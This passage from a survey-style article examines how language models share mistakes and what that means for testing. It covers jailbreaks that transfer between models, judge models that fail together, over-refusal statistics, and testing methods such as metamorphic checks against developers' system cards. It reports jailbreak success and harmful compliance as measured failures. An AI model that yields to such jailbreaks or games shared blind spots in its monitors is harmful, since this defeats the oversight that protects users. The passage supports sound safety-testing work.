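A tester comparing GPT-4.1 with Sonnet would have seen no disagreement on 10 of the 14 questions that both got wrong. The numbers are small, and the result for Opus could be chance. Ding also suspects that the answer key is wrong for a few GPQA questions.

### Shared safety failures

There is much less direct evidence on safety than on factual questions, and most of it comes from small or open models. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. A judge model found a harmful answer from at least one model on 509 prompts. Exactly one model failed on each of 159 of these prompts, and all seven failed on 18.

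If the seven models had failed independently at their observed rates, about 1,370 prompts would have made at least one model fail, and almost certainly none would have made all seven fail. The actual results differ partly because nearly half the prompts were harmless. But even if only the 3,178 prompts labelled malicious could cause failures, about 1,250 of them would have made at least one model fail if failures were independent. The failures therefore overlapped heavily, partly within model families. On 43 prompts, all three Gemma models failed and no other model did.

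*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that 200 of 480 adversarial prompts drew unsafe answers from all three models tested. Overall, 64.8 percent of answers were unsafe, so if the models had failed independently, all three would have failed on at most about 131 prompts. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) compares how often jailbreaks succeed in five categories of harm and finds correlations as high as 0.97 between models from different developers. But with only five data points per model, a measured correlation of 0.9 could reflect a true value from about 0.1 to 0.99.

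No prompt in ORFuzz's first sample made all five models over-refuse, which suggests that over-refusals overlap less between models. But the models were small, and the sample did not include prompts designed to make several models over-refuse at once.

The most informative experiment on jailbreaks used models whose entire training was controlled by the researchers or publicly documented. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 models with a billion parameters each. The researchers started with 75 models that had been through only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. These came from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 text collections. The researchers then made two safety-trained versions of each model, using the same examples in a different order.

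Each of the 150 models answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, the team calculated how closely their non-refusal rates matched from prompt to prompt, corrected for sampling noise. The last column shows, of the prompts that one model failed to refuse at least nine times in ten, the share that the other model also failed to refuse that often.

| What the two models share, besides safety training | Correlation | Reliable jailbreaks that also work reliably on the other model |
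|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run and text | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Text only | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Even models that shared neither were vulnerable to many of the same jailbreaks. The judge often misclassified refusals as compliance, so the true failure rates were lower than measured. But the team's own labels for four of the models confirmed that models from the same run were more alike.

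### What makes models fail alike

Hard inputs are the best-supported cause of shared mistakes. Many of the jailbreaks in the experiment by Chang and colleagues combined one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 templates, and some templates and requests worked well on almost every model. When the team subtracted the average effect of each template and each request, the gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the correlation between different runs was then at most about 0.48, so much of their similarity came from prompts that were hard for all the models. Difficulty doesn't fully explain shared mistakes, however, because Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, too little to explain why more capable models make more similar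 mistakes.

Overlapping web data is a popular explanation with less direct support. Spiro suggests it as one reason for the correlated forecasts. The models' errors by topic also resembled those of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed, which is consistent with the models having picked up human biases from the web, but that comparison covers only five topics. In the jailbreak experiment, changing the training text as well as the run lowered the correlation by only 0.032. This small drop does not rule out web data as a cause, because several of the 25 text collections were mixtures or filtered versions of one another, so models trained on different collections were still trained on many of the same pages.

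A model trained on another's outputs could learn its mistakes. None of these studies isolates this cause, so its importance is conjecture. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions both missed, and Kim and colleagues know of no public link between them. Shared training data, shared weights or an undisclosed partnership could explain the match. Goel and colleagues left out pairs from the same developer partly to avoid this problem, but a company can also train on a competitor's outputs.

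The evidence on shared safety datasets is indirect. Chang and colleagues repeated the safety training of three pretrained models with a different set of safety examples. The gap in correlation between models from the same run and models from different runs hardly changed, at 0.178 compared with 0.175. The effect of the pretraining run therefore does not depend on one particular dataset. However, the comparison does not show whether models trained on the same safety examples fail more alike than models trained on different ones. Developers of open models can all use the same public safety datasets, but it is unknown how much the private datasets of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic overlap.

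Preference data records which of two answers a person or model chose, and developers use it to train models to give answers like the chosen ones. Spiro conjectures that this training makes models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with capability among models trained to follow instructions. This fits Spiro's conjecture but could have other causes. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples but left the preference data unchanged, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of preference data.

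The effect of similar methods is harder to assess. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing an architecture was associated with 7.6 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers. But many models there with the same architecture are fine-tuned from the same published weights, so the extra agreement may come from those weights rather than the architecture. Goel and colleagues found signs that switching to Mamba, a different architecture, may not make mistakes more diverse.

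Inherited weights have a large effect of their own. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run with the same starting weights and the same text in the same order, the new models correlated with the original ones at only about 0.84. Tiny differences in how the hardware rounds numbers were evidently enough to produce a model with different weaknesses. Models built from the same pretraining run, such as a model and its fine-tuned copy, are therefore the most likely to fail together. They are also among the models most clearly meant to behave alike, so premise 4 tends to be weakest for the pairs that best satisfy premise 1.

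## How many failures a comparison misses

A comparison can still be useful when models share mistakes. Even Knight and Leveson's programs failed less often in a vote of three than alone. To decide whether a second model is worth running, a tester needs to know what share of the first model's failures it would expose. That share depends on how often each model fails and how strongly their errors are correlated.

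### From error correlation to a detection rate

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) work this out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* for two models that each judge whether claims are true. False agreement here means that both models accept the same false claim. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and FA the share that both accept.

If the models' errors were independent, FA would equal *p*₁*p*₂. The difference between the real rate and that product is the covariance of the errors. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two models' errors gives the correlation ρ, and an error with probability *p* has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)). Rearranging gives the rate of false agreement:

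FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

A comparison exposes the errors that the models don't share. For the more accurate of the two models, the exposed share is:

share exposed = 1 − FA / min(p₁, p₂)

Suppose one model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the other accepts 5 percent. The standard deviations are 0.300 and 0.218. At a correlation of 0.26, FA is 0.005 + 0.26 × 0.300 × 0.218 = 0.022. Out of 1,000 false claims, the better model accepts 50, and the other model also accepts 22 of those. Comparing the two models therefore exposes the remaining 28, or 56 percent of the better model's mistakes.

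| Error correlation | False claims both models accept, per 1,000 | Better model's mistakes exposed | Worse model's mistakes exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.26 | 22 | 56% | 78% |
| 0.36 | 29 | 43% | 71% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 50 | 0% | 50% |

In the last row, the worse model repeats every mistake of the better one, but the comparison still exposes the 50 mistakes that only the worse model makes. A much more accurate second model therefore guarantees a high detection rate, whatever the correlation. If the first model accepts 10 percent of false claims and the second accepts only 1 percent, comparing them exposes at least 90 percent of the first model's mistakes.

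The same formula works for judge models that choose between two answers. The three judges that Hossain and colleagues tested on a safety dataset were wrong 29 percent of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.60. For two judges with those figures, FA is 0.29² + 0.60 × 0.29 × 0.71 = 0.208, so the second judge would expose only 28 percent of the first one's mistakes.

The formula counts every input on which both models are wrong. For free text, it gives only an upper limit on false agreement, because two wrong answers can differ.

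### What fifteen models got wrong together

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text follows from another, and the sentiment of film reviews.

The researchers measured each model's verdict in two ways. They asked the model if the claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". They also used a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it reads the text).

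When the researchers used the models' own answers, pairs of models jointly accepted an average of 30.2 percent of false claims, partly because many models said yes too readily. This kind of bias forces mistakes to overlap, however differently the models work. For example, if two models each accept 60 percent of false claims, they must jointly accept at least 20 percent. To remove the bias, the researchers adjusted each model's threshold for saying yes until it accepted as many claims as its probe did. The average then fell to 13.3 percent.

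Even after this correction, 8 to 37 percent of what a typical pair of models both accepted was false on three of the datasets. On the simple facts, less than 3 percent was false.

Probes had a lower rate of false agreement, 9.1 percent, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the errors in the models' answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). On average, comparing two probes missed 61 or 57 percent of the better probe's mistakes, depending on how the researchers trained them.

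### Why changing the model family hardly helped

A tester who chooses a second model from another family to get different mistakes may see little reduction in false agreement. With one type of probe, pairs from different families had a lower error correlation than pairs from the same family (0.26 compared with 0.36), but false agreement was only slightly lower (8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent). With the other type, the correlation was also lower for pairs from different families (0.35 compared with 0.42), but false agreement was slightly higher (8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent).

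Two of the five families contained only one model each. Both models were less accurate than average and could appear only in cross-family pairs, so the next table leaves them out. It uses the first type of probe and splits false agreement into the two terms of the formula.

| Pairs of models | Expected if errors were independent | Added by correlation | False agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
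| Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |

Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement here, so reducing correlation by about a fifth lowers total false agreement by about one percentage point. That reduction disappeared when the researchers compared only models of similar size. It is also small compared with the differences between pairs of models, whose false agreement ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent.

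Choosing the two models with the least correlated errors can increase false agreement. On the simple facts, the least correlated pair had a false agreement rate of 4.9 percent, while the best pair had 0.6 percent. On questions about a passage, the rates were 12.8 and 6.3 percent. The least correlated pairs contained weaker models, whose extra mistakes outweighed the benefit of lower correlation.

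These results may understate the value of using a model from a different family to find rare failures. The probes in this comparison were wrong on about a fifth of claims, and at that error rate two models share many mistakes by chance. If two models have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the comparison misses a share *p* + ρ(1 − *p*) of each model's mistakes, which is close to ρ when *p* is small. If each model fails on 1 percent of prompts, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the share of missed failures from 37 to 27 percent. It is unknown whether using a different family lowers the correlation that much for rare safety failures.

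The small benefit of a different family is compatible with the earlier paper on cross-model perplexity, in which Gorbett and Jana concluded that on some tasks a model from another family makes a good verifier even if it is no more accurate. The two findings measure different things. The earlier experiments scored how well a verifier's perplexity ranked wrong answers above right ones, and that score can be fairly high even if the verifier shares many of the mistakes. Suppose a verifier perfectly picks out every mistake it doesn't share and does no better than chance on the ones it does. If it shares 54 percent of the mistakes, it will score 1 − 0.54/2 = 0.73, which is what cross-model perplexity averaged on MMLU.

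In the earlier data, too, the signal seems to come from mistakes the models don't share. For one pair of models on MMLU, perplexity when only the generator was wrong was nine times its average in the other cases, including those where both models were wrong. On one of the earlier tests, TriviaQA, cross-model perplexity also worked better when the verifier was much more accurate than the generator, scoring 0.78, compared with 0.59 when the two were close in accuracy.

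The earlier paper recommends using a peer from another model family for knowledge questions with a fixed answer format. The later paper instead recommends measuring each candidate's accuracy and shared errors on inputs like those expected in use. This is safer, since family alone predicted so little.

### Certifying shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to prove, without that knowledge, that some shared errors exist. The tester writes pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72", and asks each model about the two claims separately.

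A model that accepts two contradictory claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, even if the tester doesn't know which one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor, and the rate of false agreement can't be lower than that.

| What both models accept | What really happened | What the tester can tell without an answer key |
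|---|---|---|
| Both claims | A shared error | The models share an error |
| Only the false claim | A shared error | Nothing, because the models look as if they agree on the truth |
| Only the true claim | Two correct verdicts | Nothing, for the same reason |

Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. False agreement is then 10 percent, and the consistency floor is 6 percent.

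In the other 4 pairs, at least one model gives a consistent set of wrong answers. If both do, the tester can't detect the shared errors from the verdicts alone, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" on those pairs would make the wrong answers correct without changing anything the tester can observe. The researchers prove that no statistic calculated from unlabelled verdicts can raise the floor unless the tester assumes something about which claims are true.

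Such assumptions can be badly wrong. The Dawid–Skene method, for example, estimates error rates from patterns of agreement by assuming that models err independently, so it tends to count a shared error as evidence that the models are right. For most pairs of models judging film reviews, the upper limit it gave for the rate of false agreement was below the true rate.

After the models' answers were corrected for their bias towards yes, the floor certified between 30 and 78 percent of false agreement, depending on the dataset. It did much worse on some probes trained on both claims of each pair. For one type of probe, it certified only 5 percent of the false agreement on questions about a passage, because both probes had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one in 73 percent of cases. This check finds less in a model that rarely contradicts itself, even though such a model is more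 useful in most respects.

In safety testing, the method would suit judge models better than the models they grade. A tester could ask two judges whether an answer follows a rule and, separately, whether it breaks the rule. If both judges said yes to both questions, the check would reveal an error they share. It would find nothing if both consistently mistook a harmful answer for a compliant one. The check also requires that the answer either follow the rule or break it, but not both, which is doubtful when the rule is vague.

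The floor also doesn't show which of the consistent agreements are wrong. Gorbett and colleagues therefore ranked the claims that both probes accepted, with those that the less certain probe had only just accepted first. In the top 10 percent of that list, 23 percent of the claims were false, compared with 10 percent in a random sample. A classifier trained on labelled shared errors scored 0.82 (where guessing scores 0.5) on the dataset its training examples came from, but only 0.64 on new datasets.

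A classifier that used both models' activations did no better on this task than one that used a single model's. A probe trained to recognise true claims did better than either, scoring 0.90. When two models agree, checking the answer with a more accurate third method is therefore likely to be more useful than studying the pair further.

### When every model in the pool is wrong

Adding a third or fourth model can expose a mistake that the first two share, but only if a new model avoids it. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every model in a pool got wrong. The largest pool contained 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

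| Test | Models | Questions | Questions all models got wrong | All-wrong rate (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 330 | 17 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 63 | 5 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA science questions, free response | 18 | 79 | 10 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |
| GPQA science questions, multiple choice | 52 | 130 | 0 | 0% (up to about 3%) |

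The last two rows show how much the question format matters. Chen took multiple-choice science questions, removed the options and asked for a written answer. The multiple-choice version had no question that every model got wrong, probably because some models guess correctly. If 18 models each picked at random from four options, the chance that all of them would be wrong is only 0.6 percent. A multiple-choice test can therefore make a comparison look more reliable than it would be on open-ended questions.

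Comparing models can miss a large share of the mistakes made by the best model in the pool. The best model on MATH-500 got 54 of the 330 questions wrong, and the other 66 models also got 17 of those wrong. Comparing it with the entire pool could therefore miss up to 31 percent of its mistakes. On the programming problems, all the other models also failed 5 of the 11 problems that the best model got wrong.

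### Why figures for pairs are not enough

Researchers usually report how much errors overlap between two models at a time. Chen used a statistical model to test whether these pairwise figures can predict the all-wrong rate, the share of questions that every language model gets wrong. In the statistical model, each language model gets a hidden score on each question and is wrong if the score falls below a threshold. The scores follow bell curves, with correlations chosen so that each pair of language models is wrong together about as often as in the real data. For MATH-500, the statistical model predicted an all-wrong rate of about 2.3 percent, less than half the observed 5.2 percent.

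No method based only on pairs can be reliable here. Chen's proof uses an example with three models, which works out as follows for two pools that each answer four questions:

| Question | Models that are wrong in the first pool | Models that are wrong in the second pool |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both pools, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one. Every error correlation is therefore zero in both pools, so looking only at pairs could not distinguish the pools. But the all-wrong rate is 0 percent in the first pool and 25 percent in the second. Comparing all three models would flag every question with a mistake in the first pool but could miss question 1 in the second.

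The gap between prediction and reality grows with the number of models. In a simpler version of Chen's calculation, which used one correlation for all pairs, the prediction was accurate for two models but 2.5 times too low for 67. Questions that every model gets wrong would produce this pattern. Suppose 5 percent of questions are of this kind, and each model independently gets 10 percent of the rest wrong. Two models will both be wrong on 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1² = 5.95 percent of questions, and five models will all be wrong on 5.001 percent. Adding more models of the same kind then exposes almost no new failures, but it still adds harmless disagreements for someone to review.

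The all-wrong rate also limits the accuracy of any method that picks one of the pool's answers. If every answer to a question is wrong, neither taking a vote nor sending the question to the most suitable model can return a right one. On MATH-500, no such method could exceed 94.8 percent accuracy.

Differential testing can get around this limit, because models that are all wrong may still give different answers. The tester then sees a disagreement, but has to get the right answer from outside the pool. The all-wrong rate is therefore an upper bound on the share of inputs where every model fails and none disagree. When the tester compares only refusal labels, a model can be wrong in only one way, so the two rates are equal.

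Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for pools of models that are less likely to settle on the same wrong answer. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair's responses compressed together, since two texts with similar structure compress into a smaller file than two texts with little in common. They subtracted the effects of length and character frequency.

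They then picked sets of five models whose responses differed most by this measure, and tested them on ten unrelated benchmarks. A majority of the models agreed on a wrong answer to 11.4 of every 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate sets. All five models were wrong on 0.39 fewer questions per 100. These gains are modest, but the method needs no answer key, so a tester could use it to choose among equally accurate candidates.

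### How far the numbers apply to safety

Chen's all-wrong rates are based on 17, 5 and 10 questions, so their confidence intervals are wide. Some of those questions may reflect errors in the answer key or the grading program rather than mistakes the models share. The best model scored 83.6 percent on MATH-500, which is low for a leading model of 2026 and makes such errors more plausible. The programming result is less likely to be affected, because Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution.

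Five judge models voted on each answer to the free-response science questions. The all-wrong rate rose from 12.7 to 24.1 percent when Chen required all the judges to accept an answer, and fell to 3.8 percent when one judge's approval was enough. Removing the options may also have made some questions ambiguous, so that a reasonable answer did not match the key.

None of these tasks tests safety. The closest measurement comes from Mishra and colleagues, who tested seven small open models. All seven gave harmful answers to the same 18 of 6,000 prompts, an all-wrong rate of 0.3 percent. Some of these failures are debatable, since the judge model marked 163 of 1,050 sampled answers as harmful, while one of two human annotators marked only 103.

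The rate of 0.3 percent is small compared with the figures for mathematics and science, but harmful answers were rare overall. The safest model, Qwen 2.5 14B, gave harmful answers to 1.5 percent of the prompts, or about 90. Every model failed on 18 of those, so comparing its harm labels with those of all six other models would have missed a fifth of its failures. For Gemma 3 27B, which gave harmful answers to about 370 prompts, the same 18 are only 5 percent of the failures.

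## Tests for the failures that agreement hides

To find mistakes that models share, a tester needs an oracle that works even when all the models agree. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, suggest judging an oracle by the evidence a tester would cite to defend its verdict. In a cross-model comparison, that evidence is another model's answer, which may have the same fault. Other methods rely on a known relation between two answers from one model, or on a written document.

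| Method | Main cost | Main cause of false positives | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model comparison | Running a second model | Different policies, or several acceptable answers | Mistakes that the models share |
| Metamorphic testing | Writing the relation, then running the same model twice | A change to the prompt that also changes its meaning | Mistakes that the model makes consistently |
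| Specification-based testing | People's time to interpret the document and check verdicts | Vague claims and judges' errors | Anything that the document or the prompts leave out |

### One system, two related inputs

Metamorphic testing runs one system on related inputs and checks a relation that must hold between the outputs. A tester may not know the square of 8,317, but does know that −8,317 must have the same square. If a program gives different squares for the two numbers, at least one is wrong. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) traces the method to a 1998 report and stresses that it takes little effort, since a program can apply one relation to millions of inputs.

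Le, Afshari and Su (2014), in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, used the idea to test compilers. Their tool, Orion, runs a program *P* on a set of inputs *I*, records which statements run, and deletes some of those that never do. The shorter program *Q* must then behave like the original on those inputs:

Q(i) = P(i) for every i in I

The compiler still has to produce correct code for every other input, so the deletions can change how it optimises the program. If the compiled versions of *P* and *Q* give different outputs on an input in *I*, the compiler has a bug.

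In one example, a program from GCC's test suite made ten checks and would abort if any failed. All ten passed, so the abort commands never ran, and Orion deleted five. This made the function short enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy it into the code that called it. Two optimisations then conflicted. One loaded three one-byte values as a single four-byte block. The other treated that load as undefined behaviour, because it read past the end of the data, and left out instructions that set the values.

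Le and colleagues reported 147 bugs in GCC and LLVM in eleven months that the developers confirmed. Most made the compiler silently produce wrong code, whereas most of the bugs Csmith found had caused crashes. The method needs only one compiler, so it works even for a language that has no others to compare.

### What each compiler test found

*An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques* (Chen, Hu et al., 2016) compared this method with two forms of differential testing on old versions of GCC and LLVM. Each technique ran for 90 hours on the same sequence of Csmith programs. The team counted bugs by finding the later compiler change that fixed each failure. Counting failing programs would have been misleading, because one GCC bug made 877 programs fail and three others made only one fail each.

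| Technique | Compilations per program | Bugs found | Bugs that neither other technique found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing different compilers | 11 | 26 | 5 |
| Comparing one compiler's optimisation settings | 5 | 31 | 7 |
| Equivalence modulo inputs | 45 | 16 | 5 |

Comparing different compilers found 18 bugs that equivalence modulo inputs missed. Equivalence modulo inputs found 8 that the comparison missed, and both techniques found another 8. Equivalence modulo inputs was slow because it made eight variants of every program and compiled each at five settings. It tested about 5,000 programs per compiler, while the cross-compiler comparison tested 28,000.

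In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave all three techniques the same programs, including the shortened variants. Comparing compilers found 34 bugs. Equivalence modulo inputs found 16, all of which at least one of the other techniques also found. The extra bugs that equivalence modulo inputs found in the first experiment therefore came from the new programs it created, not from a better way of recognising wrong output. A tester could have found them by running the variants through several compilers.

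Comparing compilers with each other would miss a bug they shared, and Chen and colleagues warn that compilers can share bugs when they share source code. Language models share many more mistakes than unrelated C compilers seem to, so checking a model against itself could help more than checking a compiler against itself did.

### Rewording a harmless request

For refusals, the simplest relation is that a harmless change of wording should not change the decision. If a model explains how to "photograph" a bride in dim light but refuses to explain how to "shoot" one, at least one decision is wrong. The tester doesn't need to know the developer's policy, because any sensible policy treats the two requests alike. The test therefore avoids the false positives that policy differences cause when a tester compares models from different developers.

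The relation holds only if the rewording keeps the meaning. Anonto and colleagues included a rewording in their collection if a program scored its similarity to the original prompt at 0.60 or more, where identical texts score 1. This filter is loose, so some pairs may deserve different answers. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that language models used to write new relations can produce ones that sound plausible but are invalid.

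The largest experiment of this kind tested ordinary language tasks instead of safety. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 relations to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2 in 561,267 tests. The models broke the relation in 18 percent of tests on average. The team read 967 of these violations and judged 62 percent to be real faults. The most common cause of false positives was a change to the input that went too far or not far enough. In one test, a simulated misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul".

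Cho and colleagues also had an answer key for the original questions, which shows what metamorphic testing missed:

| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

The original answer was wrong in about 37 percent of tests, and the relation held in nearly three quarters of those. A model that misunderstands a question usually misunderstands the reworded version too. Some of the answers counted as wrong were acceptable alternatives, especially when the task was to name the relationship between two people or things. But the relation held for most wrong answers on each of the other three tasks as well.

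In 11 percent of the tests, the original answer was right but the relation did not hold. An ordinary benchmark would have marked these as passes. In most of them, the model probably got the altered version wrong.

Random variation causes false alarms here too. The team repeated the 99,099 tests that had failed until each had run ten times. Only 28 percent failed every time, and 38 percent failed in half the runs or fewer. The within-model baseline used to compare two models would also work for comparing two wordings.

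Rewording a prompt would not expose a model that refuses every version of a harmless request, or one that gives the same dangerous advice however the user asks. Comparing the model with others would expose the fault if they don't share it. Each method can therefore catch failures that the other misses, but neither catches a mistake that every model makes on every wording.

### Testing a model against its developer's claims

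Checking models against a written document can expose even those mistakes. The constitution audits described earlier used developers' rules. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) used system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests and expected behaviour. It checked Anthropic's statements about Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's statements about GPT-5.5 in three areas: self-harm and mental health, violent or otherwise harmful content, and bias.

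Software first picked out relevant sections of the two cards and split them into single statements. Three researchers then voted on which statements were claims about the model, which claims a tester could check by sending prompts, and which of those a refusal could support. They also matched the claims with 97 harmful requests from a public benchmark, SORRY-Bench. For each match, at least two researchers had to agree that the model's answer would be evidence about that particular claim, not just that the request was on the same topic.

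| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Statements extracted by software | 178 |
| Safety claims | 56 |
| Claims that prompts can test | 29 |
| Of those 29, claims covered by an existing prompt | 17 |
| Of those 29, claims that a change from refusal to compliance would contradict | 11 |
| Of those 11, claims covered by an existing prompt | 9 |

Most of the 27 untestable claims described internal behaviour or an evaluation that outsiders could not repeat. For some testable claims, checking for refusal is the wrong test. One card says that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so an example of compliance would support the claim.

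Claude refused 94 of the 97 original requests and GPT-5.5 refused 93. The researchers then gave both models 1,836 automatically altered versions of the requests. Three judge models voted on every answer and flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but seemed to comply with an altered version. Three people reviewed all 312 cases and confirmed 19 of them, or 6.1 percent.

In 159 of the flagged cases, the altered request no longer had the original harmful intent, so answering it was not the failure the test was meant to find. In another 94, the reviewers decided that the model had not actually complied. The remaining cases were unclear, or the reviewers disagreed about them. Running the flagged prompts four more times would not have removed most of these false alarms, because the judges also labelled about 80 percent of the new answers as compliant.

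Only 28 percent of the flagged prompts had kept the harmful intent, compared with 89 percent of a random sample of 150 altered prompts. Models are more likely to answer a request that has become harmless, so looking for compliance tends to select prompts that have lost their harmful intent. A tester who checks only a random sample of altered prompts will therefore overestimate how many flags are valid.

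The 19 confirmed cases contradicted six of the nine claims, but that result depends on very few answers. Four of the six concerned Claude and mental health, where the reviewers confirmed only one harmful answer, which counted against all four. One answer about bias counted against a fifth. That claim came from a passage about Claude's results on a specific bias test, so an answer to a different kind of request may not contradict it. The study is better evidence that both models sometimes answer requests they should refuse than that two thirds of the claims are false.

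Specification-based testing can catch a failure that both models share, because it checks each model separately. It also avoids blaming a model for following its own developer's policy. In this study, however, it required far more human work than comparing refusal labels, and it left 12 testable claims without a prompt. Nobody reviewed the answers that the judges had not flagged, so the results omit any harmful answers that the judges mistook for refusals.

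### Looking for outputs that should differ

In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) treated agreement, rather than disagreement, as the sign of a fault. They looked for two inputs with different meanings that a model treated as the same. The work is now dated because newer systems have replaced the image generators they tested.

Most of those generators use a model called CLIP to turn the prompt into a list of numbers. If CLIP gives "a shelf with a few books" and "a shelf with many books" nearly the same numbers, the generator has little information to tell them apart, so at least one picture is likely to be wrong.

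The method had three steps:

1. A program compared every pair of sentences in a large collection of captions. It kept the 150 pairs that CLIP treated as most alike, out of those that a second language model treated as clearly different.
2. GPT-4 read these pairs and described the patterns in them. It found 14, including failures to register negation, numbers, and words such as "few" and "many".
3. GPT-4 then wrote new pairs that fitted each pattern.

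Two of the researchers judged pictures without knowing which method had produced the prompts. They found at least one wrong picture for 80 percent of the new pairs, compared with 20 percent for pairs based on randomly chosen captions. The patterns were therefore systematic weaknesses.

The same inputs caused errors in every image generator tested, so comparing the generators with one another could have missed many of these faults. About 70 percent of a small set of the inputs also caused errors in two generators that did not use CLIP, or may not have. The method can miss faults too, because it discards any pair that the second language model also wrongly treats as alike.

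Tong and colleagues suggest the idea could work for language models. A tester could ask for the maximum dose of a medicine for an adult and then for a toddler. If the model gives the same number both times, at least one answer is probably dangerous, even if every other model gives that number. The check would miss two doses that are different but both wrong.

### Reviewing a random sample of agreements

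These methods find some of the failures that a comparison misses, but they don't measure how many it misses. The direct way to measure that is to have people review a random sample of the prompts on which the models agreed.

Suppose reviewers check 300 agreements and find no failures. If the true failure rate among agreements were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

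p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1 percent

A quick approximation for large samples is 3 divided by the sample size.

Even a 1% limit can allow many shared failures, because the models agree on most prompts. In the earlier example, two models answered 10,000 prompts, and the comparison flagged 892, of which 100 were real failures. The models agreed on the other 9,108, so up to 91 shared failures could remain. The next table shows how this limit changes with the size of a clean sample, assuming each review takes five minutes.

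| Agreements reviewed without finding a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Shared failures that could remain | Minimum share of failing prompts that the comparison flagged | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 865 | 10% | 2.5 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 91 | 52% | 25 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9 | 92% | 250 hours |

Even if 300 reviews find no failures, the tester still can't rule out that the comparison missed almost half of the prompts with a failure. If the reviewers had found three failures, the estimated failure rate would be 1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.2 to 2.9 percent.

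These limits assume that reviewers recognise every failure. If they overlook one in five, the limit after 300 clean reviews rises to about 1.2 percent. Judge models would be cheaper, but even a large panel can be only about as informative as two independent judges, and the judges may make the same mistakes as the models they grade. Testers can use the consistency floor to prove, without human labels, that some shared errors exist, but it gives only a minimum, not the maximum they need.

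The sample must also represent the prompts on which a failure would be serious. In a random sample of ordinary traffic, nearly all the agreements will be about harmless subjects, and a rare but serious failure is unlikely to appear. A tester can draw a separate sample from each risky topic and calculate a limit for each.

### Planting known faults

A tester can also plant faults and count how many the test catches. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies that used language models as oracles for software. They found that researchers usually judged an oracle by how closely it resembled a known one, and less often by how many planted faults it caught.

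Planting a fault in one of two models tests whether the prompts expose the fault and whether the comparison detects the resulting difference. It can't measure how often both models naturally make the same mistake. Measuring that requires reviewing cases where the models agree.

The easiest approach is to plant faults in answers. *EngTrace* (2025) tested judge models on engineering solutions by adding one defect to each of 120 correct ones. Half the defects were wrong digits, and half were wrong rules or formulas. Each judge also read the original version of the altered step, and a defect counted as caught only if the judge flagged the altered version and not the original. Without this control, a judge that flags everything would get a perfect score. A safety tester could replace some of one model's answers with known violations and see which ones the comparison between models flags.

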